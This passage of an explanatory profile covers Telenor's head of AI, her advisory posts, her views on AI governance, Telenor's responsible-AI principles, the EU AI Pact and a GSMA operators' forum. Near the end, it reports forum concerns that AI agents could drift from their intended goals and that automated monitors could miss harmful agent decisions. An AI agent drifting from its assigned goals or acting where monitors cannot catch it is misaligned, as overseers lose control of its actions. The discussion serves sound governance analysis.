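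Research groups submitted 122 outlines and then 50 full applications for the money, UiB reported. The council chose six centres to start in 2025, according to the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The council also spent NOK 62 million of the AI billion on 30 doctoral projects in companies and public bodies.

### Flanders and Singapore

TM Forum's speaker biography is the only source for two more advisory posts. One is a seat on the international advisory board of Flanders AI, a regional government programme in northern Belgium. The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* put the plan's budget at €32 million a year, including €12 million for research. The board was meant to help Flemish companies judge whether that research was useful, according to TU Delft's *Flanders AI Impulse Program*.

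The board existed, since NorwAI's page of December 2021 mentions it in the biography of another adviser, Sophie Vandebroek, a former chief technology officer of Xerox. Martinkenaite's biography on the same page does not mention it, so if she joined, it was probably later.

Her other post, according to her TM Forum biography, is on the Singapore government's "International Advisory Council on Ethical use of AI and Data". The official body has almost the same name, without "International". *Council Members of the Advisory Council on the Ethical use of AI*, from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, does not include Martinkenaite among the 11 original members, who came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba and from local institutions. She could have joined later, or the biography may refer to a different group. OpenGov Asia reported in 2018 that a panel of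 international experts would support the council.

ZDNet's 2021 interview was about Singapore and listed her other policy work, but did not mention a Singapore post. IMDA's *ATxAI 2024*, the programme of an AI conference, lists her as a featured guest on a panel about regulating generative AI. This shows that the agency knows her, but not that she sat on the council.

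## How does she think a company should govern AI, and what is her role now?

Martinkenaite spent years helping to write AI principles and lobbying over AI law, and her job now includes putting such rules into practice at Telenor. According to a speaker biography that names no publisher, she is senior vice president and head of AI, and used to lead the research unit. Her duties include building responsible AI governance across the group. Companies use "responsible AI" to mean their own principles and procedures for developing and using AI acceptably. She also leads Telenor's effort to change its business with AI and advises top management on digital technology. Outside the company, she lectures on executive MBA courses and reviews EU-funded AI research programmes.

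No known announcement gives the date of her move. She was still head of research and innovation on 7 November 2023, when Folkestad reported on the NHH conference, and the speaker biography was online by 8 November 2025, so she changed jobs at some point in those two years. Telenor already listed her as a senior vice president, her current rank, before she took over the research unit.

Her job is both to spread AI through the company and to build the rules that restrain it, and these duties could conflict. Combining them means that whoever plans a new system can consider its risks from the start. But someone whose success depends on how much AI the company uses also has a reason to be lenient with doubtful projects, so it matters who else can stop them.

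### Values from above, procedures from below

In an episode of Etzel's *MetaDAMA*, a podcast from the data management association DAMA Norway, she explained how a company should govern AI. The episode was released on 13 November 2023 and introduced her as head of research. The episode notes are mostly the host's summary, so the ideas are hers but much of the wording may not be. They open with a quotation, evidently from her, that success requires "strong buy in from top-management" and a strong flow of "change agents", presumably employees who push for new ways of working.

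She thought telecom companies risked "missing out" on AI or "messing up" with it. She also thought the industry still had to catch up, and that operators could best stand out by using AI to serve customers better.

In her account, AI governance begins with data. A company needs reliable ways to store and process data, and rules for using it securely and ethically, before it can build advanced AI. Executives' biggest worry, according to the notes, is that they cannot trace their data. For example, if a chatbot quotes the wrong price and engineers cannot trace its data, they will not know whether the cause was an outdated price list or an error by the model in reading it.

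She then set out six steps. The company decides on its core values and asks how AI might challenge them. It writes AI principles that suit its business and risks, and turns them into actions people can take. After that it seeks endorsement, builds a governance structure, and trains its staff.

Top management thus declares the values at the start and presumably endorses the result. In between, employees lower down develop the procedures, which makes sense because the people who build and run AI systems know best where those systems fail. The weakness is that training comes last, although staff need some understanding of AI's risks before they can turn a principle into a procedure. Martinkenaite partly addresses this by asking for a strong data culture among all employees, not only the specialists.

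A year before the podcast, she had blamed slow adoption on leaders who did not understand AI. In the podcast, she also made data professionals responsible for explaining what they know to everyone else, and said they needed expert support themselves. She wanted companies to make it safe for people to admit that they don't understand a system. That is sensible advice, since an employee who hides their confusion may approve a system that nobody has properly checked.

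Her most demanding advice was that companies do "anything possible" to be able to explain how their models work. Telenor's *The path ahead with artificial intelligence* asks whether models with billions of parameters can be explainable at all, and leaves the question open. The article names no author, so it is evidence of Telenor's view, not hers.

Explanations may also help less than expected. In *Responsible AI*, a slide deck from Telenor's research unit, Van den Abeele summarised earlier studies and reported that explanations had mixed effects on people's trust in AI. Even people who trust a system exactly as much as it deserves may not make better decisions with it unless their own knowledge fills gaps in the system's. Telenor planned to test this on technical staff making important decisions with AI.

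### One chatbot, three levels

Martinkenaite described AI governance as having three layers, but the podcast notes do not list them. GSMA's *Governance model for ethical AI* also has three levels. Hers may have been similar, though there is no evidence that Telenor uses the GSMA's model. The following example of a customer-service chatbot is invented to illustrate that model.

Suppose an operator's customer-service team wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills. At the first level, the team assesses the risks itself, with help from a "champion", a colleague with special responsibility for responsible AI. They notice that the chatbot could show one customer's bill to another, a kind of leak that Van den Abeele lists among the things that could go wrong with AI. The team makes customers log in first, tells them they are talking to a machine, and gives them a way to reach a person. The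 remaining risk is small, so the team goes ahead.

The sales department then asks for the chatbot to offer discounts to customers who threaten to leave. In tests, it offers older customers smaller discounts because few of them have left in the past. The team cannot agree on whether this is fair, so the champion refers the question to an AI ethics committee, the second level. A data scientist can measure the gap in discounts, but the committee needs a lawyer to judge whether it is illegal discrimination. The committee advises the team to offer everyone the same discount.

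Later, the finance department wants the chatbot to disconnect customers who do not pay. Some of them may depend on their phone line for a medical alarm, so a mistake could do serious harm. This decision belongs to the third level, a board of senior executives. The board might refuse, or let the chatbot prepare cases for a trained employee to decide.

The model keeps simple projects moving because most never reach the committee. But the committee sees only what the team refers to it, and the team wants to launch its product. If nobody had compared the discounts by age, the problem would have gone unnoticed. The GSMA suggests that compliance staff monitor systems and that auditors check them independently, but it treats both as additional support. Both groups should have a more central role, since they may be the only people likely to find a risk the team has missed.

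### Telenor's principles and the AI Pact

Telenor has published six principles for responsible AI, covering human values, rights and privacy; fairness; data governance; safety and security; transparency and explainability; and human oversight. They apply to Telenor's companies and anyone acting on the group's behalf. Telenor also wants its staff to weigh the risks and benefits of each use of AI. The document is undated, but its definition of an AI system closely matches one the OECD adopted in November 2023, so this version is probably no older than the podcast.

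Two of Telenor's promises are specific enough to apply to the chatbot. The company says it will tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and that a person with appropriate training must make the final decision when an AI-driven decision would "significantly impact human values". Telenor includes dignity and non-discrimination among those values, so a chatbot probably could not disconnect vulnerable customers on its own.

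Much of the rest commits Telenor to less. The company "recognizes" that AI can be biased and "promotes" openness about how it uses AI. It does not promise independent audits or a way for customers to challenge a decision, although the Commission's expert group had listed auditing and redress as parts of accountability. It acknowledges the importance of involving employees and their representatives before it introduces tools that affect their working conditions, but it does not commit to doing so.

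The document follows much of the approach that Martinkenaite described. Telenor starts from its values and existing rules, states principles for AI, and then uses them to write internal guidelines and playbooks, for instance on generative AI. Telenor also says it promotes staff training on the principles. But the playbooks are internal, so outsiders cannot see what a project team has to do. A customer can check whether a chatbot identifies itself as one, but not how many projects Telenor has changed or stopped. Given her duties, Martinkenaite probably worked on the principles or their use, but the document names no one.

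Telenor's Nordic business made a narrower commitment when it signed the AI Pact, a voluntary programme in which companies prepare for the AI Act. Telenor's announcement is undated but was online by April 2025. More than 230 companies have signed the Pact's pledges, according to the European Commission, which runs it. Signatories promise to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify their high-risk systems, and teach their staff about AI, according to Pingen's *Over 100 Companies Commit to EU AI Pact*. More than half of the first signatories made extra promises, such as ensuring human oversight or labelling deepfakes. In its announcement, Telenor mentions stronger internal governance and shared knowledge, but doesn't say whether it made any of the extra promises.

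The promise to identify high-risk systems is the most useful, because a company that knows which of its systems are high-risk can start fixing them before the rules for listed high-risk uses apply in December 2027. The Commission publishes a list of signatories, but the list does not show whether a company has found all its high-risk systems. Telenor's announcement does not mention Martinkenaite, so her part in the Pact is undocumented too.

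Researchers at NHH, led by Jonas Hammerschmidt, conducted a case study of responsible AI at Telenor, the insurer Gjensidige, KPMG and Equinor, and NHH planned a discussion of the findings in February 2026. According to NHH's *Responsible AI in Norwegian Practice*, the researchers identified difficulties in expanding AI while complying with the rules, and saw digital and sustainability departments becoming closely connected. The study is not fully independent, because all four companies are partners of the research centre behind it, but it is more likely than Telenor's own publications to show where the principles fail in practice.

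### The operators' roadmap and the Oslo forum

Telenor has also committed to a method it shares with other operators, the GSMA's Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap. The GSMA launched it in September 2024, after developing it with a group of operators and the consulting firm McKinsey. Operators use the roadmap to assess how responsibly they use AI now, decide how far they want to go, and identify the steps to get there. It covers five areas: vision and values, governance, technical controls, work with outside partners, and managing change among staff.

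Telenor was one of the 19 operators that had committed to the roadmap at its launch, but not one of the five that championed it. The GSMA called this the first time a whole sector had committed to a common approach to AI, although 19 companies are not a whole sector. The roadmap gives Telenor a way to measure its progress, but operators assess themselves, and the GSMA's launch announcement mentions no duty to publish the results.

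Telenor and the GSMA hosted a forum on responsible AI in Oslo in November 2025, using the roadmap as the basis for discussion. Managers came from Telenor, Deutsche Telekom, KPN, Liberty Global, Orange, Telefónica, Telia and Vodafone. They found that no two operators govern AI in the same way, according to the GSMA's *Building trust in the Age of AI*. This suggests that the roadmap had not produced common practice more than a year after its launch, though the GSMA had always meant operators to start from different levels. The participants favoured a "fast lane" for low-risk uses and a slower one for sensitive uses.

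They also discussed suppliers, because operators buy much of their AI from other companies and may not be able to see how it works. They concluded that operators should examine a supplier's transparency, data handling and risk management as well as its price, and keep checking after signing the contract. In their view, the operator remains responsible for how it uses a system that someone else built. ETNO had argued in 2020 that hardware and software makers should bear more of the legal liability. The two positions are compatible, because an operator can answer to its customers for a faulty chatbot and still seek compensation from the supplier.

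AI agents, systems that can make decisions and act with little human direction, were the hardest subject. Participants asked who is responsible when an agent makes a harmful choice, and worried that agents could drift from their intended goals or become too complex for staff to follow. They agreed that human oversight is essential, but expected to need automated monitoring as well, because large numbers of agents would work too fast for people to supervise alone.

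These two conclusions are hard to combine. If software monitors the agents and alerts a person only when it detects a problem, that person may never see a harmful decision that the software misses. Operators would therefore have to decide which actions an agent may never take without approval, such as disconnecting a customer. The participants called for clear limits on what agents may decide, but the GSMA's account includes no examples.

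In her only quoted remark, Martinkenaite called the forum "a place where we can act truly as an industry" and said it was valuable to meet colleagues with similar challenges. The GSMA does not attribute any of the conclusions on suppliers or agents to her.

### After the 2026 reorganisation

Telenor announced a new management structure on 27 May 2026, effective 18 August. The company replaced its four business areas, including the Nordic one that had signed the AI Pact, with a structure built around countries. The heads of the Nordic companies joined the group's top management. Telenor said in *A new organisation for stronger customer focus and value creation* (2026) that the change would bring decisions closer to customers and substantially reduce administrative costs.

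The new structure divides responsibility for AI among several executives. Jon Omund Revhaug, the new chief technology and transformation officer, leads changes to the business that depend on technology. Inger Gløersen Folkeson, the chief corporate development officer, is in charge of the AI Factory, the AI computing service that Telenor opened to customers in late 2024. Elisabeth Melander Stene, the acting head of people, is responsible for building the staff's AI skills. Cathal Kennedy, the previous technology chief, was to stay at Telenor in a role the company had not yet specified, according to TelecomTV's *Telenor revamps, appoints new tech and sovereign AI factory leaders* (2026).

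Telenor's notice does not mention Martinkenaite or a head of AI. This reveals little about her job, because the notice covers only top management, which she was not part of before. It is unclear from the notice whom she reports to and who now has the final say on AI governance.

TM Forum's speaker page for its Copenhagen conference on 23–25 June 2026 lists her as Telenor's head of AI. That is the latest dated evidence of her title, from after Telenor announced the reorganisation but before it took effect. No later source has turned up to confirm whether she still holds the post.
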